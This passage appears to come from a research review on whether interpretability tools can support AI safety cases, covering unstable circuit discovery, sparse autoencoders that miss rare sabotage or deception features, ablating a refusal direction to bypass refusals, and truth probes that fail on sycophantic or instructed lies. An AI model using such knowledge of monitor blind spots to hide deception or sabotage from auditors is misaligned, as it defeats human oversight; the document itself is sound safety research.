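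Pairs disagreed less often on simpler statements, but still too often. The simplest explanation for an affected person has only two possible versions, yet 39.5% of pairs disagreed on it. The table shows that agreeing on one setting would not solve the problem either. The metric made the most difference, but 59.4% of pairs that shared a metric still disagreed.

Much of the instability came from circuit size, because the statement included a size class and the accepted circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. Mahale therefore removed size from the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of connections. The flip rate fell to 27.1%, the share of pairs that still disagreed about which layers were responsible.

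A flip rate of 27.1% can still be consistent with the filing rule. If a statement has an 80% share, two randomly chosen analyses both support it only 64% of the time, so up to 36% of pairs can disagree. But the 27.1% is an average over circuits of very different sizes. All circuits of 5,000 connections led to the same statement, as did all circuits of 10,000. Among circuits of ten connections, which made up a third of the total, 45% of pairs disagreed, which is too many for any statement to have had an 80% share.

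Mahale also compared the circuits with random sets of connections of the same sizes. Among sets of equal size, the flip rate was 27.5% for the discovered circuits and 42.3% for the random sets. The random sets had at first seemed more stable, with a flip rate of 67.7%, but only because a random set of 1,000 or more connections touches every component of the model and always leads to the same statement. The equal-size comparison shows that the circuits contain information about the model, though not enough for two analysts to rely on reaching the same statement.

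The study covers one small model and one task with no safety implications. A larger model has more places where a circuit could lie, and Mahale does not predict whether the flip rate would rise or fall. A replication on Pythia-160m was planned in advance but had not started when the paper appeared. The study also used only settings that one software library offers, so it leaves out some methods an analyst could defend.

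### Whether the circuits are equivalent

Critics could reply that circuits can look different and still do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied a copying task in which a model is given a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. They searched for circuits separately in four word-frequency bands, from rare to common, and in a mixed control. Three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits.

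Some connections appeared in the circuit for only one frequency band, but when Makou and colleagues added them to the core that all the circuits shared, they helped on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In the four larger models, the connections that most bands shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests did detect real differences in small transformers that had learned two separate rules. Makou and colleagues conclude that a search finds one of many interchangeable circuits. If the same is true of the name task, the flip rate may only measure which of these circuits the software happened to find.

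Mahale answers this objection by checking whether the GPT-2 circuits get the same sentences right. On average, two circuits agreed on 60.3% of sentences, counting those that both got right and those that both got wrong. Some of this agreement is coincidence. Two circuits that are each right 70% of the time will agree on 58% of sentences even if their mistakes are unrelated. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

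kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Mahale's circuits scored 0.015, so they were right about similar numbers of sentences but not about the same ones.

This shows that the circuits in the study are not interchangeable, but many of them may also be bad circuits. Average accuracy rose from 51% for the smallest circuits to 95% for large ones. If accuracy means preferring the correct name to the other one, as is usual for this task, 51% is no better than chance, and circuits performing at chance will disagree. About half of the accepted circuits were accepted for their comprehensiveness, which measures how much damage removing the circuit does. Almost every circuit passed the threshold for that metric, while 78% failed the one for sufficiency, which measures whether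 the circuit can do the task alone.

An auditor would reject a circuit that cannot do the task. Makou and colleagues' circuits for the four larger models all kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy, so the two studies may both be right about the circuits they examined. An auditor would learn more from the flip rate among GPT-2 circuits that do the task well than from the overall rate of 73.2%.

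Even Makou and colleagues' circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits found on common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. An auditor whose claim covers unusual inputs could not use a common-word circuit in place of a rare-word one.

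### One circuit or one claim

For most purposes, an auditor needs every acceptable circuit to support the same safety claim, which is a weaker requirement than finding a single correct circuit. A safety case has to establish a claim about the model, and two circuits can describe different mechanisms but match on everything the claim covers. This is guaranteed if only one circuit passes the tests, but it can also be true when thousands pass.

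In discussing the toy networks, Méloux and colleagues consider a similar view, that an explanation needs only to be useful for prediction and control. They point out that two formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, so an engineer can use either. Researchers cannot choose between circuits as freely, because they know only that the circuits agree on the inputs they have tested.

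In the name task, every circuit with perfect accuracy supports the claim that GPT-2 can pick out the right name in these sentences, so an auditor could accept that claim without choosing between the circuits. The claim that late layers make the choice does not meet the requirement, because other acceptable analyses point to early layers. A developer who wanted to put a monitor in the late layers would need stronger evidence for that claim.

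The same reasoning applies to the toy model that writes insecure code. If one auditor reports path A and the other path B, their disagreement does not undermine the claim of presence. But neither report supports the claim that switching off the reported path makes the model safe. If the auditors compare their reports, they will discover this before anyone relies on the repair.

Mahale's filing rule is too lenient for claims that a mechanism is absent. Suppose 96 of 100 defensible analyses find no mechanism for deception and four find one that passes the same tests. At a tolerance of 5%, the rule would let the developer file that no such mechanism exists, because 96% of the analyses agree. But a single sound demonstration refutes that claim, so the auditor should examine the four dissenting analyses and accept the claim only if there is a good reason to reject each one. Counting analyses makes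 more sense for a general description of how a system works, which is what Annex IV requires.

Agreement is also not evidence for a statement that is too vague to be wrong. Mahale's largest circuits always agreed with others of the same size, but so did random sets of connections. An auditor should check that random circuits, or circuits from an untrained network, do not support the claim equally well.

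The result depends heavily on who decides which circuits are acceptable. If the tests are too easy, circuits that cannot do the task will pass, and hardly any claim will survive. If the range of methods is too narrow, agreement is too easy to reach. For example, a developer who allowed only one search method with one setting could report a share of 100%. Mahale's protocol requires developers to declare the range of choices and cite support for each option. For a safety case, the auditor should also be able to add options that the developer left out.

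The circuits could also all agree because researchers tested them on the same sentences, none of which triggers path C. More circuits from those sentences would not reveal path C. The auditor would need circuits from different kinds of input, as in the comparison of rare and common words, or evidence from the weights that does not depend on the choice of inputs.

An auditor could search for disagreement directly instead of waiting for analysts to disagree by chance. Chen and colleagues found rival circuits by penalising overlap with earlier ones, and a similar search could reward circuits that pass every test but contradict the safety claim. If the search found such a circuit, the developer would have to weaken the claim or justify a further test that excludes the rival. Finding none would be stronger evidence if the same search had already found a second mechanism that researchers had built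 into a model organism.

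## Feature dictionaries and what they leave out

The parts of a circuit are rarely easy to interpret. Sparse autoencoders give auditors a dictionary, which is a long list of labeled features. Anthropic's 2024 plan to monitor features of high concern works only if the dictionary contains those features. Researchers usually judge a dictionary by how well it reconstructs the model's activations and how well its labels fit, but it can score well on both and still lack a feature that an auditor needs.

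### How a sparse autoencoder works

According to the superposition hypothesis, single neurons are hard to label because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept gets a direction in the activations, and the directions rarely interfere because only a few concepts are present at once. If this is right, each activation is roughly a sum of a few directions, which a sparse autoencoder is trained to find.

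Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list z, with one number per feature. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction d by that number and adds up the results to get a reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W, the directions and the constants b and c to minimise the average, over millions of activations, of

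‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error, and the other, weighted by λ, penalises active features. The penalty uses the size of each number in z because a count of active features changes in jumps, which gives training no gradient to follow. As Barez and colleagues explain, designers fix the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the numbers in z tiny and the directions long, without making fewer features active. Neither term depends on what the model does with the activation.

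### The standard scores

Researchers usually report four scores. Reconstruction quality is often given as explained variance, where x̄ is the average activation:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) ÷ (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Sparsity is the average number of features active on each token. To measure loss recovered, researchers replace the real activation with the reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts the next token. They compare this with how much worse it predicts when the activation is replaced with zeros. If the model's prediction loss is 3 normally, 10 with zeros and 3.35 with the reconstruction, the loss recovered is (10 − 3.35) ÷ (10 − 3), or 95%.

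This percentage can make a reconstruction look better than it is because replacing activations with zeros increases the loss so much. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary that recovered 96% of the loss in a small chat model. The reconstruction still increased the loss by 0.39, so the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by about a third.

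For the labelling score, a language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of the feature. A language model then uses the description to predict which other passages activate the feature, and the score measures how often those predictions are right.

### A dangerous direction worth 0.01% of the variance

Suppose the common directions in a layer have a total variance of 100. One more direction, at right angles to them all, represents an intention to sabotage. It is active on one token in 10,000, with a strength of 10. On those tokens it is as large as everything else combined, since 10² = 100, but its share of the variance is tiny:

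strength² × p × (1 − p) = 100 × 0.0001 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.01

A dictionary that captures this direction and leaves an average error of 5 on the others explains 95.00% of the variance, while one that misses it completely explains 94.99%. The gap would not show up in the average prediction loss either, which would rise by only 0.0005 even if omitting the direction increased the loss by 5 whenever it was active.

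Training also favours leaving out the sabotage direction. A dictionary has a limited number of entries, and capturing this direction reduces the average error by 0.01. An unimportant direction with a strength of 2 that is active on one token in a hundred would reduce the error by 2² × 0.01 = 0.04, so it gets the entry instead. The unexplained 5% of the variance could contain about 500 directions like the one for sabotage.

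In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found the same bias in artificial data. They generated activations from 3,200 known directions, some active thousands of times more often than others, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequently active.

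### Different seeds and different features

The features a dictionary contains also depend partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then matched features one to one between the dictionaries to maximize average similarity. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

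Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries for Pythia-160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their features, of which each had about 32,000. Dictionaries for the larger Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Even among nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of these unshared features had good labels. One dictionary contained a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature's closest match in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words, often in foreign-language text. An auditor with only the second dictionary would not have known that the first feature was possible. The most rarely active features were often missing from every other dictionary, which is a problem for anyone looking for rare misbehaviour.

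More training data makes features more reproducible, but the usual scores, such as reconstruction, level off much earlier. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of the features strictly matched, compared with 29% at 50 million tokens.

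They also used SAEBench, a benchmark that adds practical tests to the standard scores. It checks, for example, whether a single feature can identify a known concept, and whether switching off a few features makes the model lose its knowledge of one subject without harming the rest. Dictionaries trained on less data often matched or beat the reference, and the results did not improve consistently with more data. Two dictionaries can therefore perform about equally well on these tests while sharing very few features. Both may be useful tools, but the scores cannot show that either contains the uniquely correct list of features.

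Ghosh and colleagues mention a more favourable explanation from other research. Unstable features tend to fall within the same few regions of the activations in every run, so the dictionaries may be dividing the same space differently, much as a text could be described by the sum and difference of its sentiment and topic values instead of the values themselves. The information survives, but a monitor built on one labelled feature does not carry over to another dictionary.

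### A refusal feature that depends on the training data

Unusually, Kissane and colleagues already knew a direction that a good dictionary should contain. Earlier work had found this "refusal direction" by subtracting a chat model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. Removing the direction makes the model much less likely to refuse. Kissane and colleagues trained one dictionary on general web text and another on chat conversations, using the same model, the same settings and 400 million tokens for each.

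On chat data, the two dictionaries recovered 95.1% and 96.2% of the loss. The gap in explained variance was wider (75% and 81%), but neither score indicated that one dictionary lacked a clear refusal feature. The web-text dictionary needed more than 32 features to reconstruct the refusal direction as well as a single feature from the chat dictionary did. Its best candidate for a refusal feature responded to words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it seemed to represent mentions of harm more than the decision to refuse. Removing the chat feature bypassed the model's refusals slightly better than removing the original direction did, while removing the web-text feature worked less well.

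The study covers one model with half a billion parameters and one dictionary per dataset. Its remedy is to train on data that contains the behaviour of interest. For a model secretly planning sabotage, examples of this behaviour would be scarce, as Goldowsky-Dill described. Developers would also have no reference direction they could use to detect that the feature was missing.

### Good labels for untrained networks

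An auditor can use a good label to predict which text activates a feature, but the feature may reflect patterns in the text that the model never learned to use. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by replacing the weights of Pythia models with random numbers. They trained dictionaries on the activations of these randomized models and labelled the features automatically. They then had a language model judge, from the label alone, whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature.

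In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, labelling scores for the random and trained versions overlapped. The difference between the two was clearer in the smallest models. Scores fell close to chance when every token received fresh random noise as its input, so the method did not give high scores to everything.

Another measurement did distinguish the random networks from the trained ones. Features from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, while features from the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. Random networks preserve enough of the text's structure for simple features to get accurate labels, so a high average score is weak evidence that a dictionary has found anything the model learned.

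In a related check on trained language models, Korznikov and colleagues forced each feature's direction to stay close to a random starting direction. The restricted dictionaries scored nearly as well as ordinary ones on labelling (0.87 against 0.90) and on identifying concepts from single features (0.69 against 0.72), and about the same on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). Directions could still turn by up to 37 degrees, so they were not entirely random. But the restriction should have lowered these scores much more if they depended on finding the model's true directions.

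Averaging interpretability scores across features can also hide the unreadable ones. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, describe a dictionary in which most features respond to specific pairs of words and a small remainder is responsible for all the meaningful reconstruction. The word pairs are easy to label, so the average score is high even though the important features are unreadable. They recommend weighting each feature by how often it is active. This makes the score reflect ordinary use better, but a rare sabotage feature then has almost no effect on it.

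### Harmful intent on unfamiliar prompts

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported a test of feature dictionaries on a safety task, recognising prompts in which the user intends harm. They trained classifiers for this task using Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful requests came inside jailbreaks, and some harmless prompts contained alarming text but asked only how many words it had. The final test used different datasets, two jailbreaks absent from the training data, and new harmless instructions, such as a request for synonyms.

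An ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the raw activations, scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Single features could not fit even the training examples. A classifier using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected it to handle unfamiliar prompts better than the linear probe, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

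Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect dictionary might fail this test, because the labels are based on the human concept of "harmful intent" and the model may have no single matching concept. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they use a few understandable concepts, not whether the dictionary is complete.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations, which combine all the features. Its score was 0.002 lower than that of a probe on the raw activations for familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. Marks's objection does not explain this result, because the probe could use every feature. The dictionary had discarded information about harmful intent, and tests on familiar prompts barely revealed the loss.

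Other comparisons have produced similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that classifiers built on dictionaries sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a pool of those methods does not consistently improve the pool's performance. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* studied whether a model recognises that a question has an answer, and found that features transferred inconsistently to new subject areas.

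### Improved dictionaries

Newer designs fix some known faults. The penalty in the original loss makes features too weak even when they are clearly present. TopK autoencoders avoid this by keeping only the k largest numbers in z and setting the rest to zero. In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, TopK recovered 99.9% of the true directions when all of them were equally frequent, while another leading design recovered three out of 3,200. But the 43% in the test with unequal frequencies also came from a TopK autoencoder. And in real models, Paulo and Belrose found that TopK features varied more between seeds than those of the older design.

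Another fault is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. A feature for words starting with S may stay inactive on "short" because a separate feature for "short" is active. Similarly, a general deception feature could miss a type of lie that has its own feature. Matryoshka autoencoders, which arrange features in a hierarchy, have reduced this problem. Barez and colleagues caution that better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably improve results on practical tasks.

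Madsen and colleagues would avoid the search by building the concepts into the model during training, as they did with Steerling-8B. They labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts, and the model came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The share of the prediction that passes through concepts grows with scale. An auditor would still have to examine the residual, because it could contain a motive that nobody thought to label.

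### Discovery and tests of single features

Many researchers now recommend using dictionaries to discover things but not to certify that nothing is there. Smith and colleagues used theirs to find a fault in their own data. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a classifier could have succeeded by looking for question marks. Researchers have also used features in audits to uncover hidden goals. Such discoveries can support a claim that something is present, even if a dictionary trained with another seed would have missed the feature, because researchers can check them by other means.

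Marks sees a further use when no dataset can isolate the process of interest. For example, a model may have one mechanism for saying what it believes and another for saying what the listener believes. If the listener is always right in the training data, both mechanisms give the same answers on it. Someone who can read the features might still tell the mechanisms apart and switch one off.

Before relying on a feature, researchers can test what it does. Barez and colleagues recommend three measurements:

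- **Necessity** = 1 − (behaviour after ablating the feature ÷ normal behaviour)
- **Sufficiency** = behaviour with only the feature active ÷ normal behaviour
- **Specificity** = effect on the target behaviour ÷ total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours

Suppose a model deceives in 40 of 100 test scenarios, but in only 10 after researchers ablate a feature labelled "deception". The feature's necessity is 75%, because ablating it prevented 30 of the 40 deceptions. If the model deceives in 12 scenarios when only this feature is active, the feature's sufficiency is 12 ÷ 40, or 30%. If the ablation also makes the model fail at 30 of 100 requests for fiction, the feature's specificity is 50%, because only 30 of the 60 responses affected were deceptive. The label "deception" is therefore too narrow. If the researchers had not included fiction among the controls, they would have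 reported a specificity of 100%.

These tests provide much better evidence about a feature than a labelling score does. Backup components can still make an important feature seem unnecessary, as they did in GPT-2, and researchers cannot test a feature that the dictionary lacks. Barez and colleagues also ask researchers to report how many features never activate, how many are duplicates and how many reappear when the dictionary is trained with a different random seed. They suggest supervised methods such as probes when the concept is known in advance.

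### Judging methods by practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, December 2025) describes the team's move from reverse-engineering whole models to work that it can validate on practical tasks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team learned little from lowering reconstruction error, because nobody knew how low the error needed to be or what a given error implied about a dictionary's uses. The team learned more from tasks such as detecting harmful intent.

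Under the new approach, researchers choose a "North Star" goal, such as preventing future models from behaving differently when tested, and a proxy task they can measure on current models. They try simple methods like prompting and probes before anything more complicated. They judge ambitious reverse-engineering by its results on these proxy tasks.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, objects that judging methods by proxy tasks selects whatever method performs well enough, whether or not it produces understanding. For a safety case, the harder problem is the one Joshi and colleagues raised, that success on a proxy may not transfer to the real target. Google DeepMind gives its own example of a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep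 looking for ways a proxy could diverge from the goal, and to replace it when it does.

The probe for harmful intent was near-perfect, but this may be weak evidence that it transfers to new jailbreaks, because its test included only two unfamiliar ones. Even if these were drawn at random from all the jailbreaks users might invent, the formula used earlier for model organisms gives (1 − m)² = 0.05, so the probe could still fail on up to 78% of new ones. Testing 3,850 prompts does not narrow this range, because the prompts are not 3,850 different kinds of jailbreak.

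## Probes that read whether a model takes a statement to be true

People could label examples for the harmful-intent probe by reading the prompts, but labelling examfor a lie detector requires knowing what the model believes, which nobody can look up. If a model says that a bridge is safe and the bridge collapses, the model lied only if it believed at the time that the bridge was unsafe. Otherwise it made a mistake. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition of a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. Strategic deception also requires an aim, which this definition leaves out.

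Researchers can find out what people believe by offering them bets. Someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than if it snows thinks rain is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. But researchers can read and edit the model's activations, so Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking there for a representation of truth, meaning a mechanism that tags sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They propose four criteria for calling such a representation belief-like.

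| Criterion | What the representation must do | What this excludes | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Be mostly right about statements whose truth the model should know | Signals unrelated to truth | "Most Westerners believe this" |
| Coherence | Fit the rules of logic and probability, and survive rewording | Signals that depend on phrasing | Any other property that follows the same rules |
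| Uniformity | Work in the same way across subjects | A separate cue for each subject | A property other than truth that occurs in every subject |
| Use | Guide the model's output as a belief would | Information that the model holds but ignores | A state that affects the output in some other role |

### Accurate probes that failed on negated sentences

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations, and the probes scored well on their datasets. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that those datasets contained sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but none with the word "not". When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after they trained the probes on other negated sentences. A probe that had only learned which names go together would fail this way,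 because "Paris" and "France" also appear together in "Paris is not the capital of France".

Researchers can easily add negations to a dataset, but other confusions are harder to remove. They can only label statements whose truth is settled, and the true ones also tend to be widely believed and easy to check online. Researchers cannot tell from an accuracy score which of these properties the probe detects. They also cannot test accuracy on disputed questions, such as whether AI will surpass human intelligence within a decade, though they often most want to know a model's view on these questions.

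### A search for truth without labels

Coherence seems to avoid the need for labels. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer who gives "even" a probability of 0.3 must give "odd" 0.7. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) turned this idea into a method called contrast-consistent search. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe reads the activations for each text and outputs a probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average, over many questions, of

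[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term penalises uncertain answers. It is 0.25 for answers of 0.5 and 0.5, even though they add up to 1, but only 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1. Before training, researchers adjust the activations so that the probe cannot simply detect which text ends in "Yes".

The method's inventors argued that few other features in a model were likely to be as consistent as truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the question does equally well. Let h be 1 if the question mentions an animal and 0 if it does not. A probe that outputs p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h has a loss of

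[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + [the smaller of h and 1 − h]² = 0 + 0

This is the lowest possible loss, and the probe has learned nothing about what the model believes.

The proof does not show which of these probes training will produce, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. They trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting values. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of them predicted the added word perfectly instead.

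A more realistic version of the experiment inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, described as an expert. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. When the prompt described only her general attitude, almost half the probes still learned her view on the topic that attitude concerned. An auditor would find this failure hard to notice, because a representation of someone else's beliefs can be as coherent as a representation of the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty.

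### How far truth directions generalise

More recent studies mostly use labelled examples to look for a truth direction, a single direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. They show that the negation failure depends partly on which layer researchers probe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) had suggested that it depends more on the model than on the type of probe. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onward, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on similar statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, where 0.5 is chance, because they classified true statements as false and false ones as true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both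 affirmative and negated statements.

Early layers mostly encode truth along a direction that reverses when the sentence contains "not". At layer 7, this direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, compared with about 10% for a direction that ignores negation. The two were equal by layer 12, and in later layers the direction that ignores negation explained more.

Probes failed in a different way on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country, then tested it on lists of five. It scored 0.57, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the model's representations contained information about truth that the first probe could not read. In arithmetic, probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. The arithmetic result is weaker evidence against uniformity,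 because Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could do the sums. If the model had not worked out a sum, it had no belief about the result for a probe to find.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five types of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and descriptions of ethical behaviour. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four.

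Probes trained on the five types of truth did not work on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. They scored only about 0.55. To collect these lies, Ying and colleagues first asked the model science and mathematics questions without context. They then repeated each question with a biography of a user who had relevant expertise and preferred a particular answer, and kept the cases in which the model switched to that answer.

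The probes scored about the same when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. True statements counted as lies in that test because they broke the instruction, so a probe that still tracked literal truth would have scored near 0, and one that tracked honesty relative to the instruction would have scored near 1. The probes did not reliably track either.

Training on all the datasets together produced a probe that did well on every one, so a general truth direction does exist in this model. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain truth directions that vary in how general they are, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement picks up a mixture of them. Uniformity is useful to an auditor if it lets a probe read the model's beliefs about subjects that were not in the training data. Success on familiar datasets does not show that a probe can do this, and Ying and colleagues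 warn that new types of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

Later training can also move the directions apart. Probes for ordinary truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70B model, but 0.62 in the version trained as a chatbot. An auditor therefore has to validate a probe on the version the developer deploys. All these results come from fairly weak models. According to Cooney and colleagues, one independent ranking places Llama 3.3 70B below a newer reasoning model with only two billion parameters.

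### Information a model holds and information it uses

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes carrying information from believing, using the example of tracks in the snow, which carry information about the local wildlife even though the snow knows nothing. A probe that reads truth from activations might likewise find information that the model does not believe. The probe provides evidence of association, the lowest of the three rungs of causal evidence described earlier. Only an intervention can show that the model uses what the probe reads.

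Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives a general account of how to test this. A pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria, each with its own experiment:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property. Researchers show this by training a probe that predicts the property on new examples.
- **Use:** the model uses that information for its task. Researchers remove the information, leave everything else as it was, and check that the output gets worse in the expected way.
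- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can be wrong about the property. Researchers take a case where the model fails, change the activations to indicate the correct value, and check that the output improves.

An edit can worsen a model's performance without changing its output "in the expected way". Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If the activations represent whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring both words to about 50%. If the model instead switched to "was", its performance would also suffer, but the edit would have damaged information about tense.

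Researchers do not know how the rest of the model decodes the information, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins. If g is a probe for the property and h the activations, an edit a removes the information when

uncertainty of g(a(h)) > uncertainty of g(h)

for every accurate probe that is a plausible model of the decoding. Uncertainty here means entropy, which is about 0.08 bits for a split of 99 to 1 and 1 bit for an even split. Probes for all other properties must give nearly the same predictions as before. No experiment can check every probe and every property, so Harding treats the definition as an ideal that real experiments approach to different degrees.

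Herrmann and Levinstein match Harding's information and use criteria to their own accuracy and use criteria. Their coherence and uniformity criteria have no counterpart in Harding's, because representations of properties such as grammatical number do not need them. Herrmann and Levinstein consider Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant, since anything that assigns truth values can assign the wrong one. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also rejects misrepresentation as a criterion, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves.

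For lie detection, however, the possibility of error needs a separate test. A state that is active for both true statements and popular misconceptions could represent truth with some errors, or it could represent what most people think without any. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that any theory of representation must address it. Part of its answer is that a representation's function depends on the later parts of the system that use it. An auditor can also test the probe on the model's honest mistakes. A probe for belief should share those mistakes, because a probe that always matched the facts would make every one of them look like a lie.

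Testing whether a model uses a representation is harder for belief than for grammar. Someone who changes a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular knows that the model should now prefer "is" to "are". The effect of a belief depends on the model's goal, and honest and deceptive models both benefit from accurate beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest tasks in which a false belief would lead to a worse choice. For example, a model recommending what to carry in the rain should stop choosing the umbrella if researchers push its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false. They also describe an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true and shifted its activations along a candidate truth direction. If such shifts reliably make the answers worse, the model was probably using the direction.

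Ying and colleagues' general direction did not pass a test of this kind. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, they added truth directions to the activations and measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

on 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the correct answer by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the questions covered only factual knowledge, while the general direction also mixes in variation related to sycophancy. Still, the direction that was best at reading truth across subjects was not the one that improved the model's answers. Ying and colleagues suggest that it may be useful for monitoring but not for steering.

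### Whether a model has one stable belief

All these tests assume that the model has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text may have none, even if it represents the world. A false belief is defective, but an internal state of such a model can represent the world falsely without being defective, as long as it leads to good predictions. They think later training can change this if it rewards truthful answers, because internal states then also have the function of representing the world accurately.

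Even a model with beliefs might not keep them from one prompt to the next. Poulis and colleagues cite work by Schouten and others in which adding a premise before a statement changed the probe's output for that statement. In their own experiments, asking "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement rotated the truth direction by almost 90 degrees. Ying and colleagues cite a study in which Long and others told models to deceive, and the probes' outputs matched the answers the models had been told to give rather than the facts.

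A premise can be evidence, so it may be rational for the model to change its belief after reading one. If the direction changes with the prompt, the model may be storing the same belief in another form, which is a failure of uniformity. The effect of instructions to deceive is the most troubling for an auditor. The model may have sincerely adopted the false belief, as an actor absorbed in a role might, in which case it is not lying. Or its belief may be unchanged, and the probe may be detecting what the model is about to say.

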